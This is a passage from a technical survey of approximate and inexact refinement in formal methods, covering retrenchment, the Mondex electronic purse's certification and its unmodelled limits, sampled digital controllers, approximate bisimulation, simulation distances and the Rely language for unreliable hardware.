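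### Refining each member can destroy the limit

Refining each member of a sequence, the third kind of step in the method, can stop the sequence from converging. Boiten and Derrick show this with an operation called Inc, which increases a number x by 0, 1 or 2 and leaves the choice open. A sequence in which every member is Inc converges, since its members are all the same. They then refine the even-numbered members to always add 2 and the odd-numbered ones to always add 0, and call the result EvenInc. Each member is a valid refinement of Inc, because Inc allows both increases. But the new sequence has no limit, because it alternates forever between two operations that a short program can tell apart.

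This proves their theorem that refining every member does not guarantee a refinement of the sequence. The practical damage appears at the compromise, where an engineer who picks n = 256 gets an operation that adds 2, and one who picks n = 257 gets an operation that does nothing. Increasing n therefore no longer brings the product closer to any fixed behaviour.

To prevent this, refinement must keep close specifications close. For every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that any two specifications less than δ apart are less than ε apart after the refinement. EvenInc fails this condition because it separates members that were at distance 0. Splitting each buffer with 2n places into two smaller ones is safe if items move to the second buffer whenever it has room, because the pair then behaves just like the original.

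In general, the engineer has to settle open choices the same way for every member. With the program-length metric, even a uniform change can increase the distance between two specifications if it lets an operation run in more situations than before. The specifications may differ only in what happens after some state that no program reaches. If the change makes that state reachable, a program can expose the difference. Boiten and Derrick suggest refining the members by an argument that does not depend on n, but they left the details for later work.

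### One compromise or many concessions

Boiten and Derrick object to retrenchment mainly because it "encourages inexact development steps throughout", while their own method keeps them in one place. They also find its documentation hard to relate to external behaviour, since it refers to the models' internal states. For a silent buffer with 256 places, for example, a concession would first apply at the 257th insert, but a user who then starts removing items sees nothing wrong until the 257th remove. The program-length metric counts the operations up to that remove.

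Banach and colleagues acknowledge that when one retrenchment follows another, the combined concession can quickly fill with unproductive cases. An engineer can limit this by making the individual relations stricter.

They do not reply to Boiten and Derrick directly, but their Tower Pattern technique contains an answer. It arranges the models of a system in a grid, with refinements running down the columns and retrenchments across the rows. For the store of numbers, the left column could lead from an unlimited multiset down to an unlimited queue, and the right column from a ten-place multiset down to a ten-place queue. Going down and then across gives the same retrenchment from the unlimited multiset to the ten-place queue as going across and then down. Banach and Jeske (2014), in *Retrenchment and refinement interworking*, prove theorems for constructing the missing parts of such squares.

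In a tower, only the horizontal steps are inexact. Their concessions can also help with the choice that Boiten and Derrick leave to the compromise. Banach, Poppleton and colleagues report in *Retrenching the Purse* that working out when a concession could take effect influenced their choice of bound for the sequence numbers in an electronic purse.

Retrenchment can therefore keep inexact steps separate from exact ones, but its proof obligation does not require this, so the objection still holds against a careless development. Boiten and Derrick's method enforces the separation. Its weakness is that it expresses distance as a single number, which does not show a customer what a full buffer does with the next item. An engineer could combine the two approaches here by developing the sequence of buffers in exact steps and then writing one retrenchment for the compromise, with a concession for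 the ignored item.

Refinement in the limit is older than both. Neilson (1990), in *From Z to C*, introduced constants for resource limits into the concrete model and required ordinary refinement to hold as these constants tend to infinity. The limit is necessary because no single finite buffer is large enough for every program, even though each program has one that is large enough for it. Later refinement steps may give the constants their values. Boiten and Derrick object that this hides the approximation among steps that look exact.

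Graeme Smith's "realisation" instead allows inexact steps anywhere, and the engineer keeps track of what remains true after each one. *Incremental Development of Real-Time Requirements*, by Smith and Fidge, uses it to develop a lighting controller for a university office, first assuming a perfect motion detector and light sensor and later allowing for delays and errors. A realisation step replaces a variable with a new one and states how the old and new values may differ. The same substitution turns every property already proved into a property of the changed specification. For example, if a real sensor may be wrong by up to 5 lux, the proved property "the reading equals the daylight" becomes "the reading is within 5 lux of the daylight".

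Banach and colleagues accept that retrenchment has nothing so convenient, but they see two advantages in it. A concession can specify an alternative to the normal outcome. Retrenchment can also connect models written in different terms, such as a differential equation and a digital program, while realisation requires both specifications to be in the same language.

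## The Mondex electronic purse: where an exact proof left reality out

Mondex was a smartcard that held money. A team at the National Westminster Bank in Britain developed it in the 1990s for small everyday payments, and shoppers in Swindon tried it later in the decade. Money passed directly from one card to another without involving the bank. If a design flaw had let criminals add money to their own cards, the bank could have done little to stop them.

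The team therefore aimed for E6, the highest level of ITSEC, a European scheme for rating the security of computer products. E6 requires a formal model of the security policy, a formal model of the design, and a proof that the two correspond. Woodcock, Stepney and colleagues (2008), in *The certification of the Mondex electronic purse to ITSEC Level E6*, recall that the card had an 8-bit processor and 256 bytes of working memory. They wrote the proof by hand, and it took more than 200 pages. It exposed a flaw in a minor protocol, which the designers then fixed. In 1999 Mondex became the first product to receive an E6 certificate. Other researchers later checked the published version of the proof by machine. According to Banach and colleagues, this took about a month and revealed only minor omissions.

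The proof was about models of the card, and the card differed from them in four places. The developers justified these differences with less formal arguments, which E6 allowed. Between 2005 and 2007, Banach and three colleagues, including Susan Stepney, who had worked on the original proof, described the same differences as retrenchments. This research was done on a finished product and played no part in its certification.

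### A payment in three messages

Stepney, Cooper and Woodcock (2000), in *An Electronic Purse*, published a shortened version of the development, which has three models.

In the abstract model, a payment is a single step. It moves money from one purse to another, or takes the money from the paying purse and records it as lost, or does nothing. The two main security properties are then easy to prove:

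- No value created: the total of all balances never increases.
- All value accounted: the total of all balances and recorded losses never changes.

The concrete model describes the card's actual design. The receiving purse requests an amount, the paying purse deducts and sends it, and the receiving purse adds it to its balance and sends an acknowledgement. Messages can disappear, an eavesdropper can record and replay them, and a user can pull out a card at any moment. Because the paying purse deducts the money before the receiving purse adds it, the two balances never total more than they did at the start.

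A purse that abandons a payment while money might be in transit records the details in its exception log. If one message in a £10 payment fails to arrive, the logs are as follows.

| Missing message | Does the paying purse log the payment? | Does the receiving purse log it? | Where is the £10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | no | yes | still in the paying purse |
| Money | yes | yes | in neither purse |
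| Acknowledgement | yes | no | in the receiving purse |

Neither purse alone holds enough information to show whether the money is missing. The bank can find out by comparing the two logs, because the money is missing only if both purses logged the same payment. The bank can then refund the owner.

The third model, called the between model, is needed because of a difference in timing. In the abstract model a payment succeeds or fails at once, while in the real protocol the outcome stays open until the money arrives or a purse aborts the transfer. This ruled out forward simulation, the first method tried. The proof uses backward simulation instead, which starts from the states after a step and looks for a suitable abstract state before it. This works only if the model already excludes impossible combinations of purse states and messages, so the between model adds those constraints to the protocol.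 A second refinement, by forward simulation, shows that the concrete model satisfies the constraints anyway.

### Sequence numbers and full logs

Each purse gives its payments sequence numbers. Banach and colleagues explain why these are needed, using an example of two £10 payments between the same purses. In the first, the request fails to arrive and the receiving purse logs the payment. In the second, the acknowledgement fails to arrive and the paying purse logs the payment. If the logs recorded only amounts, the bank would mistake them for a matching pair and conclude that £10 was missing, although no money had disappeared. With sequence numbers, the bank can tell that the logs belong to different payments.

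The refinement assumed that these sequence numbers could grow forever, but a card can store them only up to some limit. Banach and colleagues wrote a new concrete model in which a purse at its limit stops increasing the number and outputs a message that it is blocked. The concession records that the two models' sequence numbers may then differ, and that the limited purse outputs this message where the unlimited one would have continued normally.

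To argue that this is acceptable, they estimated how long a purse would take to reach the limit. The number goes up by a random amount, about 10 on average, so that an attacker cannot use it to leak secret information. A determined shopper who makes 100 payments a day uses up about 1,000 numbers a day, and they generously allowed for a million a year. A 16-bit number would run out in about two months at 1,000 a day, but a 32-bit number would last about 4,000 years even at a million a year.

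The estimate depends on how people use the card. Someone who made a payment every second would exhaust a 32-bit number in about fourteen years. Banach and colleagues consider an attacker who deliberately tries to reach the limit, and find that they would gain little, since the only result would be a blocked purse containing the attacker's own money.

The refinement also assumed that the exception log was unlimited. Banach and colleagues report that a real purse had room for only about five entries. In their new model, a purse that fills its log enters a "log full" state and displays "Purse blocked. Go to bank." It can make no more payments until the bank has copied the log and the purse has cleared it. The concession records the new state and the message.

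The two retrenchments have almost the same form. Each replaces an unlimited quantity with a limited one, and the purse stops when it reaches the limit. But the arguments for accepting them are different. One extra bit doubles the range of sequence numbers, so a designer can make the limit too high to reach in practice with little extra memory. The log has to store the contents of each entry, so doubling its capacity doubles the memory it uses. If one payment in a hundred failed in a way that a purse had to log, five entries would last for about 500 payments, or five days at 100 payments a day.

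Since users will fill the log, the designers had to make a full log safe. Any new payment might fail, and a purse with no room to record the failure could lose track of the money. Blocking the purse prevents this, because a purse that does nothing cannot break a security property that already holds. This argument holds however often logs fill up, although frequent blocking would inconvenience owners, who would have to keep visiting the bank.

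Banach and colleagues conclude from this comparison that an engineer can use the within relation to exclude situations that cannot occur, and a 32-bit sequence number could arguably be treated this way. Limits that the system itself must enforce belong in the concession, where the engineer has to state what happens when the system reaches them. They also doubt that Boiten and Derrick's metrics would help with the log, since a limit of five is hardly "close enough to infinity".

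### The Tower Pattern

Banach and colleagues wanted to add the card's limits without redoing the original proof, so they used the Tower Pattern, the grid of refinements and retrenchments described in the previous section. For Mondex, the grid has two columns of three models.

| Level | Original models | Models with the card's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | A: payments in one step | F: a copy of A, for sequence numbers and logs |
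| Between | B: the protocol with constraints | E: model D at the level of B |
| Concrete | C: the protocol alone | D: the protocol with a limit |

The refinements lead from A through B to C and from F through E to D. The retrenchments lead from B to E and from C to D.

The researchers built the tower from the bottom. They first wrote D and proved the retrenchment from C to D. Combining that retrenchment with the existing refinement from B to C gives a direct retrenchment from B to D. A general construction then splits this into a retrenchment from B to a new model E and a refinement from E to D. They found that E refines A, so F could be a copy of A.

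The last step is possible because A allows every operation to do nothing, as a blocked purse does. The refinements in the right-hand column therefore give an exact proof that a purse with a limited log keeps both security properties. The retrenchments across the grid only record how the two designs differ.

A purse blocked from the day of its manufacture would also refine A, so this proof doesn't show that the card is useful. For sequence numbers, the 4,000-year estimate therefore addresses usefulness, which the two security properties don't cover.

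Each limit is modelled in its own tower, in which the rest of the card stays idealised. Banach and colleagues point out that a model with both limits would need at least four cases for each affected operation, because neither limit, either one or both may apply.

### Asking for the balance during a payment

The third difference came from timing. Suppose a purse contains £20 and another purse has just sent it £10. If the receiving purse's owner checks the balance while the money is in transit, the card shows £20. In the abstract model the payment is already over, and if it succeeded, the balance is £30.

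The obvious repair was to make the purse abandon any unfinished payment before it answered a balance enquiry. The customer refused because, as Woodcock and colleagues explain, other engineers were already implementing the card and the change would have been too expensive. Banach and colleagues point out that it would also have annoyed users. Two purses could exchange money over the internet, sometimes with long delays, so a recipient who checked the balance too early would have cancelled the payment.

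The original proof avoided the problem by comparing the states of the two models rather than their answers to a balance enquiry. This made the specification of the enquiry so uninformative that the published version omits it.

Banach and colleagues handle the mismatch with the output relation, the part of a retrenchment that links the two models' outputs after a normal step. Their relation requires equal answers unless money is on its way to the purse, in which case the abstract answer may be higher by exactly the amount in transit. They set the concession to false because the states never stop corresponding. They argue that the mismatch is harmless because an enquiry only reads a balance, and the proof already allowed the same temporary difference between the two models' balances.

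This retrenchment did not need a tower. It was so close to a refinement that the researchers looked again at the original proof and found a forward simulation, which people had long thought impossible for Mondex. The balance mismatch also appears in the forward version, and they deal with it the same way.

### A clearing code that is almost unique

When a log is full, or an owner wants a refund, the bank copies the log into a central archive before the purse erases it. This happens in three stages:

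1. The purse sends its log entries to the archive and keeps the originals.
2. The archive calculates a clearing code from the entries it has received and sends the code to the purse.
3. The purse compares this with the code for its own log. If they match, it erases the log.

The refinement assumed that the function h, which turns a log into a code, is injective, meaning that no two logs have the same code. Under this assumption, a matching code proves that the archive has the right entries.

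The card used a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a code of fixed length. There are more possible logs than codes, so some logs must share a code, which is called a collision. The developers argued informally that the function was "sufficiently injective", and according to Woodcock and colleagues the evaluators accepted this as a practical and sensible compromise.

A collision matters only if the archive's copy is wrong. Suppose a purse's log contains the record of a missing £10, but the archive has received a faulty copy of it. While the purse keeps its log, the bank can still recover the correct record. But if the faulty copy happens to have the same code as the original, the purse erases its log, and the bank loses the evidence it needs for a refund.

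Banach and colleagues put this case into the concession. After the step, the purse is in the same state in both models, with an empty log. But the archive did not contain everything that had been in the log, so "All value accounted" no longer holds for that purse. "No value created" still holds, because the collision destroys a record and adds nothing to any balance.

The top of the tower also has to change, because the original abstract model assumes the owner can always recover lost money through the bank, and now some of it is beyond recovery. Banach and colleagues consider keeping F as a copy of A and loosening the relation between recorded losses in F and E from an equality to an inequality. They suggest it may be more honest to give F a separate category for untraceable money. Clearing a log would then either change nothing or move some traceable losses into that category.

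F permits either outcome each time a purse clears its log, and it doesn't limit how often money becomes untraceable. A card that destroyed records at every opportunity could therefore satisfy this part of the specification as well as one that never did.

The concession has the same weakness. Nothing in the proof depends on the length of the code, so a one-bit code would give the same retrenchment as a 256-bit code. Suppose, using invented numbers, that purses clear a million logs a year, that the archive's copy is faulty one time in a thousand, and that a faulty copy is equally likely to produce any code. An n-bit code would then lead to an average of 1,000/2ⁿ wrongly erased logs a year.

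| Length of the code | Number of codes | Logs erased wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 500 a year |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | one in about 66 years |
| 256 bits | about 10⁷⁷ | one in about 10⁷⁴ years |

A bank would reject the first design but could ignore the problem in the last. Yet all three have the same concession, because it describes the damage from a collision but not how often collisions occur.

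"Sufficiently injective" is a claim about frequency. One way to state it precisely is

Pr[h(a) = h(l)] ≤ ε, for a log l and a faulty copy a drawn from a stated distribution.

This is a form of statistical satisfaction, with a failure probability and a distribution of inputs. The retrenchment obligation cannot express either, so the number ε has to come from outside the logic. The obligation can express only that two different logs never share a code, which is false, or that two different logs may share one, which is true of every row in the table.

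Banach and colleagues supply it with an argument about the size of the code. They assume at least 256 bits and consider accidental errors and attacks separately. For accidental errors, they treat the bits of the message as random. An attacker who guessed one code every millisecond would need around 10⁶⁶ years to try them all. Someone who knew a weakness in the hash function might do much better than guessing at random, and the probability of success would then depend on what that person knew. Banach and colleagues suggest a longer code as a precaution but cannot give a figure for this risk.

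The rest of their case relies on how people use the card. Clearing normally happens at a bank, over a reliable connection, while someone is honestly trying to sort out failed payments. Forging a clearing message gains an attacker no money, although someone who wanted to hurt the card's owner or discredit the bank might still try it. These judgements about banks and criminals are good reasons to accept the design, but the validity of the retrenchment proof does not depend on them.

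### The assumption behind the whole proof

An attacker who could forge a clearing message could probably also forge a payment. The card had little room for program code, so Banach and colleagues see no reason to suppose that its designers protected different messages in very different ways. In the attack they describe, the attacker puts a purse into a device that imitates a paying purse and starts a fictitious payment. The device discards the purse's request and sends a forged message containing the money, and the purse adds the amount to its balance. No other purse has paid anything, so "No value created", the property that mattered most to the bank, fails.

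The original proof excludes this attack by assuming that nobody can forge a protected message. Proving anything about security required that assumption, but as Banach and colleagues observe, it cannot be absolutely true, so the proof needs a probabilistic risk analysis alongside it. The certification covered the cryptography outside the formal work, through "strength of mechanism" arguments. The KIV group's *Mondex Verification using KIV* describes a later machine-checked development that adds cryptography to the models in two further levels.

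The security theorem is therefore conditional. Both properties hold if nobody can forge a message and each log has its own code. The logic is exact, so the probability that the card violates either property is at most the probability that an assumption fails. Engineers can combine a proof and a probability this way only if they have a credible figure for the chance that an assumption fails. For accidental collisions, a mathematical model of the hash function provides one. A trained network usually has no such model, so its developers have to estimate its failure rate from tests.

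## A digital controller derived from a continuous design

Unlike the Mondex card, which differed from its models in four places that its developers could list, a digital controller differs from its design at almost every moment, usually by a small amount. Control engineers often start from differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes at every instant, but the computer that runs the controller acts only at intervals.

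Take a cart that has to move to a dock. Its position x is its distance from the dock in metres, and it starts at 1. To keep the example simple, suppose the motor reaches any commanded speed immediately. The continuous design sets the speed to ax at every instant, for some constant a, which gives the equation

dx/dt = ax, with x(0) = 1.

Its solution is x(t) = e^(at). The cart slows down as it approaches the dock when a = −1, and moves away faster and faster when a = +1.

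The digital controller measures the position every 0.1 seconds, multiplies it by a, and holds the resulting speed until the next measurement (a zero-order hold). Each step multiplies the digitally controlled cart's position, y, by 1 + 0.1a. For a = −1 this factor is 0.9, while the continuous design multiplies x by e^(−0.1), or about 0.9048, in the same time. After one step the two carts are 5 millimetres apart.

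Refinement with equal positions as the retrieve relation therefore fails at the first step, because the continuous model has only one possible motion from x = 1, and it does not pass through 0.9 at the right moment. A few designs avoid this problem. Banach, Zhu and colleagues (2011), in *Formalising the Continuous/Discrete Modeling Step*, note that a train braking with constant deceleration behaves identically under a zero-order hold, since the command never changes. This exception does not cover most useful controllers, because their commands change.

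An engineer could restore refinement by making the abstract model measure and hold every 0.1 seconds too. But the specification would then lose its differential equation, along with the mathematics that made the equation attractive. Banach and colleagues add that the engineer would have to rework the abstract model for every new sampling scheme.

### Stability decides what happens to small errors

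The gap between the two carts, in metres, depends heavily on the sign of a.

| Steps | Time | Gap for a = −1 | Gap for a = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.0048 | 0.0052 |
| 10 | 1 s | 0.019 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 2 s | 0.014 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 5 s | 0.0016 | 31 |

After one step the two columns are almost equal. After fifty they differ by a factor of nearly 20,000. Each step changes the old gap and adds a new error:

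next gap = e^(0.1a) × (x − y) + (e^(0.1a) − 1 − 0.1a) × y

For a = −1, this is about 0.905 times the old gap plus 0.0048y. The old errors shrink at each step, and the new ones get smaller because y does. The gap peaks near 0.019 after ten steps and then shrinks towards zero. For a = +1, the old gap grows by about 10.5% per step, and the new errors grow too.

The difference is stability. In a stable system, two trajectories that start close together move closer still, so small errors shrink. The cart is a closed loop, because each command changes the next measurement. Its feedback corrects errors when a = −1 and amplifies them when a = +1. Stability also matters for neural networks in a closed loop, whose errors are harder to bound.

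After fifty steps, the gap is 24% of the continuous cart's distance from the dock for a = −1 and 21% for a = +1. The two controllers are about equally accurate in relative terms, but a cart that has to stop at a dock needs a limit on the gap in centimetres.

A stable continuous design can become unstable when it is made digital. If the controller measured only every 2.5 seconds, each step would multiply y by −1.5. The cart would overshoot the dock by more each time, moving from 1 to −1.5 and then to 2.25, although under the continuous controller it would glide to the dock.

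### Retrenching the sampled controller

Banach and colleagues' 2007 example is a controller with an external input r, such as an operator's command. The continuous model is dx/dt = Ax + Br, where A and B are constants. The digital one calculates the same kind of expression, possibly with different constants, and multiplies it by the sampling interval T to get the change in one step. Expanding the exact solution in powers of T gives

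next gap = current gap + T × (difference between the two rates of change) + terms that shrink faster than T.

The parts of the retrenchment follow from this equation.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Retrieve relation | the two states differ by at most ε at the moment of sampling |
| Within relation | the states and inputs give the two models nearly equal rates of change |
| Concession | the two states are still nearly equal at the next sampling moment |

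The within relation restricts the inputs because an engineer can keep the two models close by adjusting the digital input. A more accurate version also includes the continuous input's rate of change, since how that input varies between samples affects the result.

The sampling interval T appears only in the concrete model and the retrenchment, so the engineer can choose it late, or change it, without altering the differential equation.

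Its weakness is the word "nearly", which stands for a quantity that tends to zero as T does. An engineer cannot work out from this how large the gap is at T = 0.1. Banach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no absolute error bounds and attribute this to the simplicity of their analysis. For the cart, the exact formula gives such a bound. With a = −1 and T = 0.1, the concession could be that the next gap is at most 0.905 times the current gap plus 0.0049|y|.

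Even this version covers only one step. With a = +1 and slightly different numbers, the proof would succeed just as easily, but an engineer would have to chain fifty concessions together to discover the 31-metre gap. Poppleton and Banach (2002) had already introduced an "evolving retrenchment" in *Controlling control systems* for a larger control system with a zero-order hold, because they needed an approximate notion of simulation that could change as the system ran.

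The 2011 work on trains does give explicit bounds. The continuous design brakes with a force that increases steadily until the train stops, and the digital version increases it in equal jumps. Banach and colleagues treat the entire braking manoeuvre as one step. The within relation requires both trains to start with the same position and speed and receive similar braking commands. The output relation limits how far apart they are at the end. The retrieve relation is always true and the concession is always false. Since a within relation does not have to hold again after the step, the gap may grow during braking without invalidating the proof.

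Their bound on the final gap is e^S × b × T × S, where S is the stopping time and b is the rate at which the digital version's braking gets stronger. Banach and colleagues also derive the exact solutions. For a train that brakes from 30 metres per second over 60 seconds, with T = 0.1, these show that the continuous version needs 1,200 metres to stop and the digital one stops half a metre earlier. The bound, however, is about 10²⁵ metres. Measuring time in minutes reduces it to about 16 metres, because S is then 1 rather than 60 and the exponential is much smaller. An absolute bound is therefore useful only if someone has checked how loose it is, since both of these are correct and both shrink with a finer sampling interval, but only the second could help a railway engineer.

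### Approximate bisimulation

For stable systems there is a stronger relation, which limits the gap for runs of any length. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, call it approximate bisimulation. It is a relation B between the states of two models, with a precision ε. Whenever B(x, y) holds, three conditions must be true:

1. The outputs of the two models differ by at most ε.
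2. For every step of the first model from x, the second has a step with the same label from y, and the new states are again related by B.
3. The same is true with the two models exchanged.

For a continuous system, a step's label is its duration, so matching steps take the same time. The two models are approximately bisimilar if, in addition, every initial state of each is related to an initial state of the other.

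By the same induction as for refinement, every run of one model has a matching run in the other, and their outputs always stay within ε of each other. When ε = 0, the relation is ordinary bisimulation. Without the third condition, it is approximate simulation, which, like refinement, holds in only one direction.

B is hard to find. The relation "x and y differ by at most ε" failed for the running total with rounding errors in the first section, because each step could push the gap past ε. Girard and Pappas instead construct B from a function V(x, y), which they call a bisimulation function. V must be at least as large as the distance between the outputs. For every step of either model, the other must have a matching step after which V is no larger than before. All pairs of states with V ≤ ε then form an approximate bisimulation with precision ε. Control engineers use a similar tool, the Lyapunov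 function, to prove that a system is stable.

For the cart with a = −1, the gap |x − y| cannot serve as V, since it starts at 0 and rises to 0.0048. V needs a reserve for errors still to come. One choice is

V(x, y) = |x − y| + 0.05|y|.

After a step, the new gap is at most 0.905|x − y| + 0.0049|y|, and the new reserve is 0.05 × 0.9|y|, or 0.045|y|. Their sum is at most 0.905|x − y| + 0.0499|y|, which is no more than the old V. The reserve shrinks by 0.005|y| in each step, enough to offset the error of at most 0.0049|y| that the step adds.

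Both carts start at 1, so V starts at 0.05, and the gap never exceeds 5 centimetres at any sampling moment. Between samples, the gap never exceeds the larger of its values at the two neighbouring samples. The bound is about two and a half times the real maximum of 1.9 centimetres, but it holds for all time and takes only a few lines of algebra to prove. If the continuous cart always stays more than 5 centimetres from a wall, the digital cart cannot hit that wall. An engineer can therefore prove safety with the differential equation and transfer the result to the computer-controlled cart.

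With a = +1 no such function exists for these carts, because V would have to be at least as large as every future gap, and the gaps grow without limit. Girard and Pappas, in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*, allow some parts of a system to be unstable, but they require those parts to correspond exactly in the two models and permit approximation only in the stable parts.

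The same work gives an example with a persistent disturbance. One system follows dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u, where the disturbance u can take any value from 0 to 1, and the other follows dx₂/dt = −x₂. If both start at 0 and u stays at 1, the first approaches 1 while the second remains at 0. Girard and Pappas use V = max(|x₁ − x₂|, 1). Whenever the gap between the two states exceeds 1, its decay outweighs the disturbance and the gap shrinks. The precision is therefore 1, and a constant disturbance causes a permanent but bounded error.

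Precisions add up along a chain of models, by the triangle inequality. Girard and Pappas also prove that if two systems run in parallel and synchronise on common events, approximating each separately gives an approximation of the whole. But the events must match exactly, so the theorem does not directly cover a component that receives another's slightly wrong output as its input.

In their work on trains, Banach and colleagues object that relying on stability is too restrictive, since a useful system can spend part of its time in states from which trajectories diverge. Their braking train, for example, has to stop within a finite time, so a gap that grows slowly may be acceptable. Retrenchment can describe such a system, while approximate bisimulation gives a better guarantee for systems stable enough to have one.

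### From equations to code

*Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016) describes how engineers can also use approximate bisimulation to replace a continuous system with a finite model. If any two trajectories that receive the same inputs converge, an algorithm can construct a finite model whose behaviour stays within a chosen ε of the original. A program can then search this model for a controller that meets the specification, and the engineer can automatically convert it into a controller for the continuous system.

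*Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2016) goes in the other direction, starting from a complete model and removing its continuous parts. Hybrid CSP is a language for communicating processes that may contain differential equations. The method turns such a process into one without differential equations and keeps the two approximately bisimilar within precisions the engineer sets.

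More recent work adds a tolerance for timing, since a program may produce the right value slightly late. *HpC* (2025), a calculus for systems that combine continuous motion, discrete events and changing connections, includes an approximate bisimulation with separate bounds on differences in output and timing. This relation can connect a hybrid model to C code generated from it, so the proof also covers the translation from model to code.

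Event-B, a modelling method for developing systems by successive refinements, originally dealt only with discrete steps. Dupont (2021), in *Correct-by-Construction Design of Hybrid Systems Based on Refinement and Proof*, extends it with theories of continuous functions and differential equations. He traces the work to Banach's ideas, but he treats approximation as a form of refinement. His approximation pattern replaces one set of equations with another close to it, and includes the tolerance in the invariant that links the two models.

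One of Dupont's cases is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller balances upright. The exact equation is non-linear because the effect of gravity depends on the sine of the rod's angle from the vertical. Designers usually replace the sine with the angle, measured in radians. At 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the error is less than 0.2%, but at 1 radian it is about 19%. The replacement is safe only if the controller keeps the rod near the vertical, so the argument must include the range of angles.

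*Event-B Refinement for Continuous Behaviours Approximation* explains that this step needs a formal record because designers commonly make such substitutions before they begin on the controller and seldom justify them rigorously. The approximation is then only implicit in the finished system. Boiten and Derrick similarly complained that resource limits disappear among exact steps.

### Counting errors in a game

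A tolerance of 5 centimetres makes sense for positions, but many deviations have no natural size, such as a program sending the wrong message. For discrete systems of this kind, *Interface Simulation Distances* (Černý, Chmelík and colleagues, 2012) measures how often a component deviates. It extends earlier "simulation distances", which applied to systems that do not exchange inputs and outputs with their surroundings.

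They describe refinement as a game between a challenger and a defender. The challenger picks either an input the specification accepts or an output the implementation produces. The defender has to answer with the same action in the other model. If the defender can do this forever, the implementation accepts every input it should and produces only outputs the specification allows, so it is a refinement.

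To obtain a distance, Černý and colleagues let the defender cheat by substituting one action for another, at a penalty set in advance. The defender tries to minimize the average penalty per action over an infinite game, and the challenger tries to maximize it. The distance is the average penalty when both play optimally. Another version gives later errors less weight.

Their example is a component that sends messages over an unreliable connection. After a failed attempt, the specification may try again as often as it likes or output "abort". One implementation, SendOnce, outputs "fail" after one failed attempt, and another, SendTwice, does so after two. Neither refines the specification, because the specification has no "fail" output. The defender may treat "fail" as "abort" for a penalty of 1.

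| | Actions in the worst case | Distance alone | Distance with a medium that never fails twice in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| SendOnce | send, transmit, failure, fail | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| SendTwice | send, transmit, failure, transmit, failure, fail | 1/6 | 0 |

The challenger makes every transmission fail, so the defender commits one error in every four actions with SendOnce and one in every six with SendTwice. If the medium cannot fail twice in a row, SendTwice always succeeds by the second attempt.

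Černý and colleagues prove that this improvement is an instance of a general rule. Running two interfaces in parallel with the same third one does not increase the distance between them, provided the components are compatible and the defender's substitutions respect certain restrictions. In the proof, the defender uses the old strategy for the original component and copies the challenger's moves in the third. The copied moves incur no penalty, so they cannot raise the average. A system designer can therefore calculate the distance for a component once and use it as an upper bound in larger systems.

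The distance also obeys the triangle inequality but need not be symmetric. Allowing asymmetry suits refinement, which is one-way, and avoids the problem that Boiten and Derrick's symmetric metrics had with specifications that leave choices open.

Fahrenberg and Legay (2012), in *A Robust Specification Theory for Modal Event-Clock Automata*, study distances between specifications with timing. Running components in parallel keeps the distances bounded, but requiring a component to meet two specifications at once generally does not. For example, "answer within 5 seconds" and "wait at least 5 seconds" are compatible, because a component can answer after exactly 5 seconds. If the second limit is 5.001 seconds, no component can satisfy both. To handle such cases, Fahrenberg and Legay add an operation that systematically relaxes specifications.

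An average can also mislead. If SendOnce and its specification both emitted a harmless status signal after every action, SendOnce's distance would fall from 1/4 to 1/8, although it would lose just as many messages. The game also has no probabilities, and the challenger can choose the worst input every time, so a classifier that fails on one image in a million may get the same distance as one that fails on all of them.

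### Between conformance and concession

The cart's tolerance works because its gap stays small throughout. Protecting a building during an earthquake is harder. An active system applies forces to counteract the building's movement, and its digital controller has to respond to shaking that nobody can predict accurately. A tolerance that fits calm periods would fail in a strong shock, and widening it to allow for the shock would make it too loose to describe calm periods usefully.

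Banach deliberately chose this demanding case for *Graded Refinement, Retrenchment, and Simulation*. In an ordinary retrenchment, a concession wide enough for a violent shock would also accept the same large deviation during a mild tremor, unless the engineer wrote a separate case for each level of shaking. Banach's graded framework restates refinement, retrenchment and simulation so that models can agree to a greater or lesser degree. This is closer to the "one tenth of a disjunction" that he and his colleagues had wished for in 2007.

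In an invented example, an engineer might give a step grade 0 if the digital and ideal models' positions for the top of the building differ by no more than a millimetre, grade 1 if they differ by up to a centimetre, and grade 2 if they differ by more. A run with grades 0, 0, 2, 1, 0 would show a brief deviation and a recovery, where an ordinary retrenchment might record only that the concession applied twice. Such grades show how large a deviation is and how it changes over the run, but the engineer would also need a probability distribution for earthquakes to work out how often a building will reach grade 2.

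## Programs on hardware that sometimes computes wrongly

A chip maker can measure how often a circuit gives a wrong result, and a programmer can use that figure to calculate how likely a whole program is to give a correct result. The methods for this calculation come from approximate computing, in which designers accept some errors in return for higher speed or lower energy use.

Some of the savings come from hardware. A memory chip has to refresh its contents many times a second. Refreshing them less often saves power but occasionally flips a bit, and running arithmetic circuits at a lower voltage has a similar effect. Other savings come from skipping work, as in loop perforation, where a program leaves out some iterations of a slow loop. *Verifying Quantitative Reliability for Programs that Execute on Unreliable Hardware* (Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard, 2016) reports that such techniques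 can make a program up to four times as fast with acceptable changes in its results.

Not every part of a program can tolerate errors. A wrong pixel in a video does little harm, but a wrong memory address can crash the program. Earlier languages such as EnerJ let programmers separate approximate data from data that must be exact, but they set no limit on how often the approximate data could be wrong. Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard (2013) introduced Rely, a language that adds such a limit.

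### How Rely works

A Rely programmer attaches a reliability specification to a function's result, as in this declaration:

`int<0.99*R(x, y)> f(int x, int y)`

R(x, y) is the probability that x and y are both correct when the function starts. The declaration means that f returns the correct result with probability at least 0.99 × R(x, y). A value is correct if it is the same as in a run on perfect hardware, so that run serves as the specification.

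The programmer also needs a hardware model, which lists the failure probability of each kind of operation. In the model Carbin and colleagues use, each unreliable arithmetic operation, unreliable comparison, or read from unreliable memory fails with probability 10⁻⁷. Writes never fail. A dot marks an unreliable operation, so `+.` is an addition that may fail.

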